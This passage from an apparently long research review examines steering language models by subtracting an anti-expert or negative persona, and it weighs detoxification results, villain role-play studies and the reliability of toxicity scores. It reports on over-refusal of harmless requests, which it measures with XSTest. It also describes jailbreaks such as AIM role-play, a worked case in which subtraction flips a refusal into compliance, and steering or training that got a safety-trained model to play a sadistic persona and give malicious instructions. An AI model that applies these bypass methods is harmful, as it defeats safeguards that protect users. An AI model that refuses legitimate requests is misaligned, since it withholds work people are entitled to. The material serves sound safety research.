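$$z + (z^+ - z^-) = z^+ + (z - z^-)$$

The system starts with the small chat model's logits and adds the difference between those of the large and small ordinary models. It can therefore behave much like the small chat model while using some of the larger model's knowledge. The small chat model solved 23.0 per cent of a set of maths problems, the steered 70-billion-parameter model 32.0 per cent, and the 70-billion-parameter model with its own chat training 51.8 per cent. The extra size helped, but steering with the small pair achieved only part of the benefit of chat training the large model directly.

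### Subtracting a model because it is weak

Subtracting a small model from a large one is useful when the fault to be removed is more common in small models. Li and colleagues designed contrastive decoding on this principle, because small models produce more repetitive and off-topic text than large ones. When they subtracted a 125-million-parameter model from a 13-billion-parameter one, human readers preferred the result for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling.

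*Contrastive Decoding* reports that a bigger size gap between the two models worked better, the reverse of the pattern in DetoxiGen. But an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences, was a poor choice for subtraction because it makes so many errors that its faults no longer resemble the large model's. At the other extreme, if the two models were identical, every word that passes the filter would get the same score, so the method could not rank those words.

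Unsteered toxicity scores in Niu and colleagues' tables barely change with model size, so a small model is not a more toxic version of a large one from the same family. This fits Zhong and colleagues' comparison, in which ROSE improved safety much more than subtracting a small model did.

Work on image generators shows more exactly what makes a negative model useful. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) introduced autoguidance, which steers an image generator away from the predictions of a smaller, less-trained version. The paper measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the generated images as a set are more like real ones. Autoguidance reduced one generator's FID from 2.56 to 1.34 with the best negative model, which was one size smaller and had seen a sixteenth as many training images. A negative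 model that differed only in having less training gave 1.51, while one that differed only in being smaller gave 2.13, so limited training mattered more than small size.

"Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself" argues that a weaker version of the same model makes broadly the same errors in the same places, but larger. To test this, the researchers damaged a good generator in two ways: dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and extra noise in the input.

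| Damage to the main model | Damage to the subtracted model | FID before guidance | Best FID with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% dropout | 10% dropout | 4.98 | 2.55 |
| 10% more noise | 20% more noise | 3.96 | 2.56 |
| Dropout | Noise | 4.98 | No improvement |
| Noise | Dropout | 3.96 | No improvement |

Subtracting a model with a stronger form of the same damage restored the undamaged model's FID of 2.56 almost exactly. A model with the other kind of damage was also worse, but subtracting it did not help.

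By analogy, a good anti-expert should exaggerate the steered model's own toxic habits, including the insults it tends to use and the contexts where it uses them. A persona built on the steered model's weights is likely to do this, while a model of another size may have somewhat different habits. That would explain why matched pairs performed better in DetoxiGen. But Karras and colleagues measured image quality, so their experiment can only suggest an explanation for toxicity.

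Sharing weights with the main model does not by itself make a negative model useful. In *In-situ Autoguidance*, Gu and Hou (2025) used an image generator as its own negative model by switching on dropout for a second run. They present the method as a strong baseline that needs no training, but its FID was 2.57, compared with 2.56 without any guidance, and a second measure of image quality became clearly worse. Dropout evidently produces faults unlike the generator's own. Similarly, a negative prompt that merely confuses a language model would not necessarily bring out its toxic behavior.

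Dilip, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How to Guide Your Language Flow*, tested autoguidance on language diffusion models, which write a whole passage at once by gradually removing noise. They trained two models and saved copies during training to use as negative models. Early in training, the models kept repeating the same phrases. The variety of their text then rose steeply, and its quality slowly improved. Only copies saved before that rise worked as negative models. Every later copy made the guided text collapse, even though they were more similar to the finished model.

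The negative model that most closely matches the finished model is therefore not always the best one. A copy from early in training has one obvious fault, repetition, and subtraction pushes the text away from it. A later copy may differ from the finished model in many small ways without showing any one fault strongly, so a large coefficient could amplify differences that have little to do with quality. This would mean that an anti-expert for toxicity should be much more toxic than the steered model but otherwise similar to it.

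Dilip and colleagues also found a way to obtain a weak model with the right faults using little compute. They attached a small network, called a probe, to an early layer of the trained model and taught it to predict the final text from the model's internal state at that layer. Probes on late layers worked less well because their predictions were too close to the model's own. A probe on the first layer was a much better negative model than a separately trained one-layer transformer, which could barely guide the main model. Probes improved a 1.7-billion-parameter model's results on all the multiple-choice tests, including by 16.8 points on one set of yes-or-no questions.

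No one seems to have trained such a probe on toxic text. It would have the same advantage as DetoxiGen's virtual tokens, since it draws on the steered model's own representations, and it would avoid a second run of the whole model. But an early layer may not contain enough information for the probe to imitate subtle abuse, which often depends on the meaning of a whole sentence.

### The largest models tested

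The largest models of known size in these experiments have 70 billion parameters. Niu and colleagues steered Llama-2-70B with trained personas, and Liu, Han and colleagues steered it with the small chat pair. Zhong and colleagues tested ROSE on models of up to 20 billion parameters. They suggest that it could help models as large as GPT-3, which has 175 billion, but list the lack of tests at 70 billion as a limitation. Si and colleagues later tested ROSE on models of up to 70 billion parameters.

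Liu, Han and colleagues also steered GPT-3.5, whose size OpenAI has not published, using only the five most likely tokens at each step. They wanted to update its knowledge of recent events, so the experiment shows that the arithmetic can work on a commercial model but provides no evidence about toxicity.

Tests on newer models have mostly used small ones. Diaconescu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, released in 2024, and Yusuf and colleagues used LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model from 2025. Llama-2, from 2023, appears to be the newest model family in which anyone has compared toxic anti-experts of several sizes. The Llama-2 results are a weak basis for predicting how much larger current models would behave, especially since those models have usually had more safety training.

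## Can a safety-trained model imitate the persona it is meant to avoid?

A prompted anti-expert works only if the model plays the bad character described in the negative prompt, and safety training teaches models not to. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, was prompted with a sadistic, evil persona and refused to role-play it. The model said it was a harmless AI assistant, then recommended empathy and personal growth. Subtracting the predictions the model makes when it responds this way would push its ordinary output away from refusals and kind words.

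A model can also accept the part and play it badly, which is harder to notice.

### How well do models play villains?

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on playing fictional characters at four moral levels. Level 1 contains moral paragons such as Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables*, and level 2 contains flawed but good people. Level 3 contains egoists, who put their own interests first, and level 4 contains villains who actively want to harm others, such as the cruel young king Joffrey Baratheon. The test set had 200 characters per level. Each model received a character profile, a scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor. This instruction helps to separate bad acting from refusal by presenting the task as a performance.

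Another language model then listed every inconsistency between the performance and the character's traits, and rated the severity of each from 1 to 5. The score was

$$S = 5 - 0.5\,D - 0.1\,D_m + 0.15\,T$$

where $D$ is the total severity, $D_m$ is the severity of the worst inconsistency and $T$ is the number of times the character speaks. The table gives the average over all models and the scores of four models with their reasoning mode switched off.

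| Model | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.39 | 3.43 | 2.93 | 2.80 |
| GLM-4.5 | 3.15 | 3.19 | 2.81 | 2.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.23 | 3.08 | 2.63 | 2.48 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.15 | 2.98 | 2.53 | 2.43 |

The models' role-playing scores fall by 0.59 points from paragons to villains. By the scoring formula, that is roughly one extra minor slip per character, so the models play villains only somewhat worse. Most of the fall comes between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, which suggests that the difficulty starts with selfishness rather than malice. Changing the prompt from "you are playing" the character to "you are" the character made almost no difference, and neither did letting the models reason.

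For an anti-expert, the kind of mistake a model makes matters more than how far its score falls. In one fantasy scene, the queen Maeve tries to charm and trick her way into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious king. Claude Opus 4.1 turned this into a shouting match in which Maeve insults Erawan and he threatens to send her back in pieces. GLM-4.6, which had the highest villain score (2.96), wrote a tense battle of wits. Yi and colleagues report that models often replace manipulation with crude aggression like this. Among villains, hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness had the largest penalties.

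They attribute the fall to safety training, but their evidence for this cause is weaker than their evidence for the fall itself. They tested only finished models, so they had no version without safety training for comparison. They argue that heavily safety-trained models such as Claude are affected most. Claude Opus 4.1 had the largest fall of the seven models tested both with and without reasoning, at 0.75 points, but Grok 4 Fast was close behind at 0.72, and Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest villain scores. The trait penalties don't fully fit the explanation either. Loyal paragons had a higher average penalty (3.43) than cruel villains (3.33), although no safety rule discourages loyalty.

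### What would such an anti-expert miss?

Nobody has subtracted the predictions of models playing these villains, so the effect can only be inferred. An anti-expert that is openly aggressive where the persona would be manipulative would give high probabilities to insults and threats, and subtraction would suppress them. But it would give low probabilities to flattery, guilt-tripping and plausible lies, so subtraction would leave these about as likely as before or even make them more likely.

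Suppose the text so far is "If you leave me, I'll be" and there are three options for the next word. "Furious" is an open threat, "lost" puts emotional pressure on the listener, and "fine" is harmless.

| Next word | Base distribution | Crude persona | Anti-expert-only DExperts, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 40% | 10% | 61% |
| furious | 30% | 80% | 4% |
| lost | 30% | 10% | 34% |

The threat almost disappears, while the manipulative ending becomes slightly more likely. A toxicity classifier would probably score this as a success because it detects rude and disrespectful language.

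The failure that Yi and colleagues describe may therefore be fairly harmless for ordinary detoxification, where developers mostly want to remove crude aggression. It would be much more serious for a developer trying to suppress deception.

### Does safety training cause the problem?

Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, tested a model before and after alignment training, a comparison missing from the villain study. Alignment training follows instruction tuning and teaches a model which answers people prefer. In the test, CoSER, the model plays three characters in a long scene. The researchers counted a scene as immoral if at least two of the three characters were immoral.

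| Measure | Moral scenes, before | Moral scenes, after | Immoral scenes, before | Immoral scenes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the characters | 15.9 | 16.7 | 13.4 | 7.0 |
| Quality of the storyline | 32.5 | 46.1 | 26.7 | 40.0 |

Alignment training raised the storyline score by about 13 points in both moral and immoral scenes. But fidelity to the character fell by nearly half in the immoral scenes, while it rose slightly in the moral ones. Alignment training covers more than safety, so the result doesn't show which part of it was responsible.

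Jun and colleagues found that five finished open models scored lower on every test when playing immoral characters. They also rewrote moral profiles as immoral ones, keeping the characters' basic personal details. This lowered Qwen3-235B's score by 22 points, while rewriting immoral profiles as moral ones raised it by 3.5. The lower scores are therefore unlikely to be simply because the villains in the collection were harder parts to play.

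Models' choices show a similar pattern. In *RoleCDE*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models dilemmas in which a role's values conflict with ordinary ethics. For instance, a trade compliance officer must decide whether to report a small violation when reporting it would delay an urgent shipment. The share of decisions that followed the role's values ranged from 13 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 59 per cent for GPT-4.1. Twelve of the models followed the role's values in fewer than half of the cases.

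Newer versions may be less likely to follow an assigned role. DeepSeek-V3 followed the role in 51 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 23 per cent. GPT-5.1 followed it in about a quarter of cases, less than half the rate of GPT-4.1. However, these roles are mostly ordinary jobs and family positions, and a model that won't break a rule when playing a compliance officer might still write convincing insults when playing a bully.

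*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026), however, cites early studies in which negative personas greatly increased toxic output, while positive personas gave only limited protection. It also notes that many jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, work by asking the model to play a character without rules. So a safety-trained model can often imitate a toxic persona under the right prompt, but a plain description of a harmful assistant, which is what most negative prompts contain, may not be enough.

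### When the anti-expert also refuses

Suppose a harmful request can lead to only two openings, a refusal or "Sure". Under the ordinary prompt the model refuses with probability 0.6. The negative prompt asks openly for evil, which makes the model more suspicious, so under that prompt it refuses with probability 0.9. With ROSE at a coefficient of 0.5, the two weights and the new probability of a refusal are:

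$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.9}} = 0.63, \qquad \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{0.1}} = 1.26, \qquad \frac{0.63}{0.63 + 1.26} = 0.33$$

Subtraction cuts the probability of a refusal from 0.6 to 0.33. With greedy decoding, a model that would have refused now complies.

The next table repeats the calculation for anti-experts that refuse more or less often. The ordinary branch always refuses with probability 0.6.

| Anti-expert refuses | ROSE, α = 0.5 | Anti-expert-only DExperts, α = 1 | Self-debiasing, λ = 10 |
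|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 95% | 99% |
| 60% | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 46% | 43% | 25% |
| 90% | 33% | 20% | 7% |

Self-debiasing does the most damage here, although it affected harmless words the least. It penalises whatever the negative prompt makes more likely, which in the last two rows is the refusal. Raising the coefficient would increase the damage in all three schemes.

This effect could be weaker in practice if, for example, the model starts its refusal of the persona differently from its refusal of the request. Gemma objected to the persona with "I am programmed to be a harmless AI assistant", whereas a refusal of the request might start with "Sorry". If the anti-expert gives "Sorry" and "Sure" the same small probability, ROSE leaves the odds between them unchanged.

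The anti-expert only needs to misbehave where the steered model would. The software adds the same user message to both prompts, so a jailbreak strong enough to get past the safety prompt will probably work at least as well under a prompt that asks for harm. Suppose that, with the jailbreak, the ordinary branch refuses with probability 0.3 and the anti-expert with probability 0.1. ROSE then raises the probability of refusal to 0.56, which makes a refusal the more likely opening. An anti-expert that fails to misbehave is most dangerous on requests the model already refuses, especially those it only narrowly refuses.

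### Do the gains shrink as safety training increases?

If safety training ruined a model's ability to imitate the persona, subtraction should help safety-trained models less. ROSE's results on CValues, the multiple-choice test of responsible behaviour, seem to show this. The first three models had only learned to follow instructions, while the last two had been through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of alignment training.

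| Model | Accuracy without ROSE | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 68.8% | 3.68 | 12% |
| Vicuna-7B | 64.9% | 2.93 | 8% |
| Chinese-Alpaca-7B | 80.4% | 3.85 | 20% |
| InternLM-chat-7B | 85.3% | 0.64 | 4% |
| Qwen-chat-7B | 89.2% | 0.06 | under 1% |

Qwen's gain is a single question out of 1,712. Models near the top of a scale have little room to improve, so a small gain doesn't by itself show that they imitated the persona badly. But limited room doesn't fully explain Qwen's result, because it still had about 11 points to gain. Its remaining errors may be harder to fix, for instance if the model doesn't know the right answer, since subtracting a bad persona can't supply missing knowledge.

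SafetyBench, the other multiple-choice test, shows no such decline. Averaged over both languages, ROSE raised accuracy by 1.05 points in the four RLHF-trained models and by 1.10 points in the six others. The largest gain, from 73.3 to 77.0 per cent, came from the RLHF-trained InternLM-chat-7B in Chinese. Without that result, the average gain for the RLHF-trained models would be about 0.7 points.

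Multiple-choice tests are also easy to answer in the persona, because the model only has to choose a wrong option and never has to write anything a safety-trained model would refuse to write.

Adversarial Contrastive Decoding is a better test because the models write full answers to harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues report the gains as differences in the harmless rate, which again makes safety-trained models look resistant. The table adds the share of harmful answers that each method removed, relative to the ordinary safety prompt. "Opposite" is the hand-written bad persona, and "optimised" is the full method with two learned prompts.

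| Model | Harmless, safety prompt only | Harmless, opposite | Harmless, optimised | Harmful answers removed, opposite | Harmful answers removed, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-uncensored | 50.4% | 84.4% | 92.2% | 69% | 84% |
| Llama-3-uncensored | 72.0% | 85.6% | 98.6% | 49% | 95% |
| Bloom-7B | 41.6% | 56.2% | 75.6% | 25% | 58% |
| Guanaco-7B | 72.6% | 83.0% | 92.2% | 38% | 72% |
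| Guanaco-13B | 78.6% | 88.6% | 94.0% | 47% | 72% |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.2% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 64% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 92.4% | 96.0% | 97.2% | 47% | 63% |

The optimised prompts raised the share of harmless answers by 42 percentage points in Llama-2-uncensored, but by only about 5 in Vicuna and Mistral, which Zhao and colleagues class as strongly aligned. Even so, the prompts removed nearly two thirds of the remaining harmful answers in those two models. In Vicuna, the number fell from 39 to 14 out of 500. They removed a smaller share in Bloom, which had much weaker safety training. The hand-written persona also removed about as large a share in Vicuna and Mistral as in most of the other models. Safety training therefore doesn't seem to have weakened the effect much, when measured by the share of harmful answers removed.

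This doesn't prove that Vicuna and Mistral played the persona well. Subtracting an empty prompt gave harmless rates of 97.6 per cent in Vicuna and 95.8 per cent in Mistral, almost the same as subtracting the hand-written persona. As with the other models, most of the benefit could come from amplifying the safety prompt, which only requires the anti-expert to refuse less than the ordinary branch.

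It is also generous to call Vicuna and Mistral-7B-Instruct "strongly aligned". Both date from 2023, and Zhong and colleagues put Vicuna among the models with instruction tuning only. A role-play jailbreak called AIM made 79 per cent of Mistral's answers harmful, even with a safety prompt. A model this easy to jailbreak probably isn't a hard test for a negative prompt.

The jailbreak test supports the idea that a high starting score hides the effect. Adversarial Contrastive Decoding raised Mistral's harmless rate by only 5 points on ordinary requests, where the rate was already high. It raised the rate from 21 to 75 per cent when the request included the AIM jailbreak, and from 44 to 96 per cent against another attack, which forbids the usual words of refusal.

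Zhong and colleagues used jailbreaks in the same way with two safety-tuned models, Safety-LLaMA and Llama-2-chat. These models already handled ordinary harmful questions so well that there was little improvement left to measure, so the researchers put a widely used jailbreak in front of every question. ChatGPT, acting as the judge, preferred the answers written with ROSE on both sets of questions. But both branches received the jailbreak as part of the query, so it may have helped elicit the toxic persona. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the reverse prompt alone would have made Llama-2-chat misbehave.

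### Results on later chat models

*PromptCD* has the largest gains on safety-trained models. On SafeEdit, a set of adversarial prompts, the share of safe answers rose from 12 to 95 per cent in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 18 to 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On the harmful questions without attack text, it rose from 55 to 93 per cent in the Llama model and from 73 to 89 per cent in the Qwen model. These gains are in addition to those already described for Llama-2 and Mistral.

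These gains make it unlikely that the anti-expert usually refused more than the ordinary branch, since subtracting it would then have reduced safety. The effect of the coefficient suggests roughly how much the negative prompt contributed. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average over four versions of the test was about 41 per cent with neither prompt.

| Setting | Average share of safe answers |
|---|---|
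| Neither prompt | 40.6% |
| Both prompts, coefficient 0.2 | 83.3% |
| Both prompts, coefficient 0.5 | 90.0% |
| Both prompts, coefficient 0.8 | 85.3% |

A coefficient of 0.2 is weak, equivalent to 0.25 in anti-expert-only DExperts, but the gain at that setting is already 86 per cent of the best. The simplest explanation is that the positive prompt produced most of the gain and the subtraction a smaller part. A run with the coefficient at zero would have settled this.

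Mu and colleagues studied a similar contrast that doesn't require the model to imitate a bad persona. They used guidance with a negative prompt that left out the chatbot's system prompt or its rules. They tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as Meta released it and a version they had trained further on examples of good and bad obedience. The table gives the percentage of tests each model passed without guidance and at the best of ten guidance strengths.

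| Test | Released model | With guidance | Further trained model | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring distracting examples | 63.3 | 78.8 | 81.3 | 83.9 |
| Hand-written conflicts with the system prompt | 51.9 | 57.7 | 66.5 | 68.2 |
| Precise format instructions | 66.6 | 77.2 | 84.0 | 85.1 |
| Attempts to steal or bypass a password | 55.4 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 79.7 |
| Simple rules under pressure | 62.3 | 64.0 | 85.3 | 86.6 |

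Choosing the guidance strength that scored best on the test overstates the benefit of guidance, and most of the small gains in the further-trained model are within the margin of error. On the distracting examples, guidance removed 42 per cent of the released model's failures but only 14 per cent of the further-trained model's. The further-trained model had less room for improvement, but that can't fully explain the difference.

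Failure to imitate a persona can't explain it either, since the negative prompt didn't contain one. More likely, training had already provided much of the benefit of guidance. The final stage gave the model pairs of answers, one that followed the system prompt and one that often did not, and trained it to prefer the first. This also moves the model away from a negative distribution, but it does so by changing the model's weights instead of its choice of each word. So even if subtraction did help safety-trained models less, that might be because they had less of the fault left to remove, rather than because they couldn't imitate it.

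A more direct test would measure how often the anti-expert refuses when it generates text on its own. Zhong and colleagues did this for Alpaca, and Zhao and colleagues did it for the two uncensored Llama models, but refusal is least worrying in these models. Measuring it in a heavily safety-trained model would show whether the failure in the worked example is common. This would take little extra work, since the software already runs the negative prompt.

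### Training the villain instead

A developer can train a model to play a persona that it won't play when prompted. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that originally refused a direct request for malicious instructions. After training on an evil character, it gave usable instructions when the request was framed to suit that character.

Zhao and colleagues' optimised negative prompt is a lighter version of the same idea. They trained the prompt's vectors on answers to 100 harmless and 100 harmful instructions. For almost every model, the answers came from Llama-2-uncensored, which refused about as often as it complied. This avoids having to get harmful text out of a safety-trained model. The training rewards the persona for reproducing the harmful answers and penalises it for reproducing the refusals:

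$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{complied}}\big[\log p(y_t)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{refused}}\big[\log\big(1 - p(y_t)\big)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log p(y_t)\big]$$

Here $p(y_t)$ is the probability the model gives each token of an answer when the learned prompt comes first. The second term directly discourages the anti-expert from refusing. The third keeps the persona's answers to harmless instructions normal, which should help specificity.

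On ordinary harmful requests, this training made little difference to the two most safety-trained models. Vicuna gave 14 harmful answers whether it had the optimised prompts or the hand-written persona. Mistral gave 14 with the optimised prompts and 20 with the hand-written persona, a gap that could easily be chance. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the hand-written persona under jailbreaks, so the large gains there can't be compared with it.

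Training can also change how a model resolves a conflict between a role and its own ethics. Lai and colleagues trained two small open models on answers that put the role first. Both models moved towards the role's values, and their general reasoning stayed about the same. An earlier copy of the model might need no extra training. In Jun and colleagues' comparison, the copy from before alignment training was almost twice as faithful to the role in immoral scenes. But its writing was also weaker, so subtracting it would push the text away from weak writing as well as from villainy.

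Two other methods leave the model's weights unchanged. Given the same prompt, the Gemma model that had refused to be sadistic played the part fully once the researchers slightly shifted its internal activations. Safety training had evidently hidden the persona without removing it. Jun and colleagues instead used contrastive decoding to strengthen the traits that alignment training had suppressed, which narrowed the gap between moral and immoral characters without making the moral ones worse. Either method could supply the negative distribution for a safety-trained model, and since both start from the steered model's own weights, they might preserve specificity better than a separately trained villain model. Whether a more faithful imitation of the persona would also suppress it more is untested.

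## How far can the reported gains be trusted?

Nearly every gain described so far is a change in a score from a classifier, a chatbot or a multiple-choice test. Such a score can improve because the persona's words have become rarer, but also because the scorer makes mistakes or because subtraction changes the output in some unrelated way.

### Do people agree with the classifier?

Schick and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate GPT-2 XL's continuations of 100 challenging prompts, with and without self-debiasing at λ = 100. Three people rated each text. The table gives the percentage of texts with each attribute.

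| Attribute | Perspective API, before | Perspective API, after | Human raters, before | Human raters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 69.0 | 31.0 | 39.0 | 19.7 |
| Threat | 16.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Profanity | 55.0 | 26.0 | 37.3 | 20.3 |
| Identity attack | 26.0 | 10.0 | 19.3 | 9.0 |
| Average of all six | 43.8 | 19.7 | 25.2 | 12.7 |

The relative falls are similar, at 55 per cent for the API and 50 per cent for the raters. Before steering, however, the raters found the attributes in little more than half as many texts as the API did. The API therefore tracked the relative improvement fairly well but was a poor guide to how much toxic text there was. By either count, self-debiasing did not remove the persona, and raters still found a fifth of the texts toxic at the highest coefficient tested.

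The raters also found the steered text slightly more fluent and coherent, although the steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia had risen. The raters worked from the same attribute descriptions as the negative prompts, so they were not a fully independent check on toxicity.

The way Jigsaw scaled the scores may explain why the API flags so much. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset in which half of the texts were toxic. If a score of 0.5 means even odds that a text from such a dataset is toxic, the same score means a 25 per cent chance where a quarter of the texts are toxic, and a 3 per cent chance where 3 per cent are. As steering made toxic text rarer, false alarms would therefore make up a larger share of the flagged texts.

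In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) detoxified a 1.4-billion-parameter model by filtering its training data, by discarding outputs that a classifier scored as toxic, and with PPLM, which adjusts the model's internal states. Human toxicity ratings broadly fell along with the API's scores. But after the strongest interventions, people judged most of the continuations that the API scored above 0.75 to be harmless. In the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30 per cent of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Cutting a text off after a fixed number of tokens can also leave a fragment such as "ass", which triggers the classifier. Schick and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both cut continuations off at 20 tokens.

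Some texts still flagged as toxic after strong steering may therefore be false alarms, in which case the API understates how well the best schemes work. The self-debiasing ratings don't show this, though, since the API flagged 1.7 times as many texts as the raters before steering and 1.6 times as many afterwards.

Hartmann and colleagues cite work showing that the API also systematically misses implicit hate speech, which a reader needs background knowledge to recognise. A steering method that replaced open insults with veiled ones would therefore get a good score.

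In the human comparison for DExperts, people judged the steered text less toxic only about 10 per cent more often than the reverse. This result is compatible with the much larger gain measured automatically. If every prompt carried the same risk, about 3 per cent of single continuations would be toxic before steering and 0.5 per cent afterwards, so someone reading one continuation at a time would seldom notice the difference.

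The retest by Lu and colleagues, who scored the anti-expert-only version with Detoxify instead of Perspective API, also supports the direction of the result.

The anti-experts in DExperts and DetoxiGen were trained on comments that Jigsaw had released with toxicity labels, and Jigsaw's API then scored the results. Hartmann and colleagues point out that such labels usually follow the annotation scheme used for the API's training data. An anti-expert can therefore lower the toxicity score by imitating whatever the API flags, including text it flags wrongly. Welbl and colleagues partly avoided this by filtering outputs with a separate classifier.

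### A measure that changes and then disappears

Perspective API still works, but Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access in February, ahead of the API's closure at the end of 2026. The API's scores have also changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49 per cent. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on another benchmark.

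A comparison within one study is fairly safe from this problem if the researchers scored the steered and unsteered text at about the same time, but a comparison between studies is not. DetoxiGen's reported lead over DExperts comes from comparing scores published in 2024 with scores published in 2021, so a change in the API could account for some of it. Hartmann and colleagues have released the API's scores for 5.9 million existing texts, which will help people study the API's errors but don't include scores for text that a new method generates.

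### ChatGPT as the judge

Most of the evidence for ROSE and Adversarial Contrastive Decoding on open-ended requests depends on ChatGPT's judgments. Zhong and colleagues used the GPT-3.5 version because GPT-4 was expensive. They checked it against GPT-4 on one set of 200 harmful questions, and against human raters on the same questions, but only for Alpaca-7B. All three rated ROSE above ordinary decoding. This agreement supports the direction of the result, but the checks didn't cover the other question sets or models with more safety training.

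The reported gains also depend on the judge's instructions. Zhong and colleagues told ChatGPT to compare two answers by how effectively each one refused, so a higher winning rate means better refusals, which is narrower than the absence of a bad persona. For the percentages of safe answers on DangerousQA and HarmfulQA, ChatGPT only had to decide whether an answer was harmful, so an evasive or garbled answer could count as safe.

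ROSE doesn't seem to make ordinary answers worse. With it, Alpaca-7B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, increased by 0.2 points, and Vicuna-7B's by 0.1. Vicuna's score on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary requests, went up from 48.2 to 52.8, though ChatGPT was the judge there too.

### Does ROSE refuse harmless requests?

A model can look safer by refusing more, which XSTest is designed to detect. It has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that a well-adjusted model should answer. Many of the safe prompts sound dangerous. One example in the judge's instructions is a question about killing time at an airport.

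Zhong and colleagues list both halves of XSTest among their test data but report results only for the unsafe half, where ROSE gained about 11 points in both Alpaca models. A model that refused every request would score 100 on that half, so without results for the safe half, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from detecting unsafe requests and how much from refusing more requests in general.

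The AlpacaEval results make a large general increase in refusals unlikely, but the benchmark's ordinary requests rarely contain alarming words, so they don't test borderline cases. There is reason to expect some increase, because ROSE amplifies the effect of a safety prompt, and the prompt in this study tells the model to avoid any "dangerous, or illegal content". If that instruction already makes the model slightly more likely to refuse the airport question, subtraction will strengthen the tendency.

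### Which harmless words disappear?

All the schemes score a word using only the text before it. After "He was killed by a", a negative prompt about violence might make "shot" more likely, and self-debiasing would penalise it even if the sentence would have ended "shot of adrenaline". Schick and colleagues note that beam search helps a little, because it keeps several partial texts and can drop one that turns out badly. The fluency ratings suggest that readers rarely notice the loss of suitable words in a short text. These losses are more serious when they repeatedly affect the same people's words.

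Xu, Pathak and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 Medium in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). They collected harmless tweets with features of African American English, versions of the same tweets in what they call White-aligned English, and harmless tweets containing minority identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those with minority identity terms.

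Stronger steering widened the gap in perplexity between African American English and White-aligned English. Without detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English. At the highest strength of GeDi, which steers with a small language model trained on labelled comments, it was almost 400 times as high. Crowdworkers also compared continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect, and found that every detoxified model was more likely to change the subject on the African American English prompts.

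Xu and colleagues trace the harm to the labelled comments. Crowdworkers who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments target minorities, so both the dialect and words for minority groups are more common in text labelled toxic. The anti-expert lacks specificity, in the sense used earlier, because it learns these features along with the abuse.

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Welbl and colleagues tested self-debiasing, DExperts, ROSE or DetoxiGen. Xu and colleagues tested PPLM, GeDi, further training on non-toxic text, and picking the least toxic of ten outputs. But DExperts probably has the same fault, because its anti-expert learned from the same Jigsaw comments that Xu and colleagues used. Its matching expert would not help, because it cancels features that toxic and polite comments share, and identity words are more common in the toxic ones. If a word is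 three times as common in toxic comments, DExperts at α = 2 divides its weight by nine. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this bias in toxicity classifiers but did not measure it in their steered text.

Xu and colleagues expect prompts to cause similar bias, even though a prompted persona doesn't need labelled comments. In self-debiasing, for example, one of the descriptions mentions hateful language "targeting someone because of their identity". This would make identity words more likely in any context, so the software would penalise them.

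Welbl and colleagues repeated the dialect result later in 2021 with a larger model. Filtering the training data hurt predictions of African American English more than predictions of White-aligned English. It also hurt predictions of text about Hispanic Americans more than predictions of text about European Americans. The original model had predicted text about female and male actors equally well, but the model trained on filtered data did not.

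When the filtered model continued tweets in the two dialects, the API flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 22 per cent of the African American English prompts and 14 per cent of the others, but human raters found the two sets about equally toxic. The API's bias therefore seems to exaggerate the difference in toxicity. The loss of predictive ability is a firmer finding because it doesn't depend on the API's scoring of the model's output. Both studies used models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and neither gives a figure for any of the schemes compared here.

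### Could something other than the persona lower the score?

Researchers have tested this possibility more thoroughly in image-describing models, where they use the formula of anti-expert-only DExperts to stop the models from inventing objects. They get the negative distribution by giving the same model a damaged input, such as a noisy image, which they hope will make it invent more objects.

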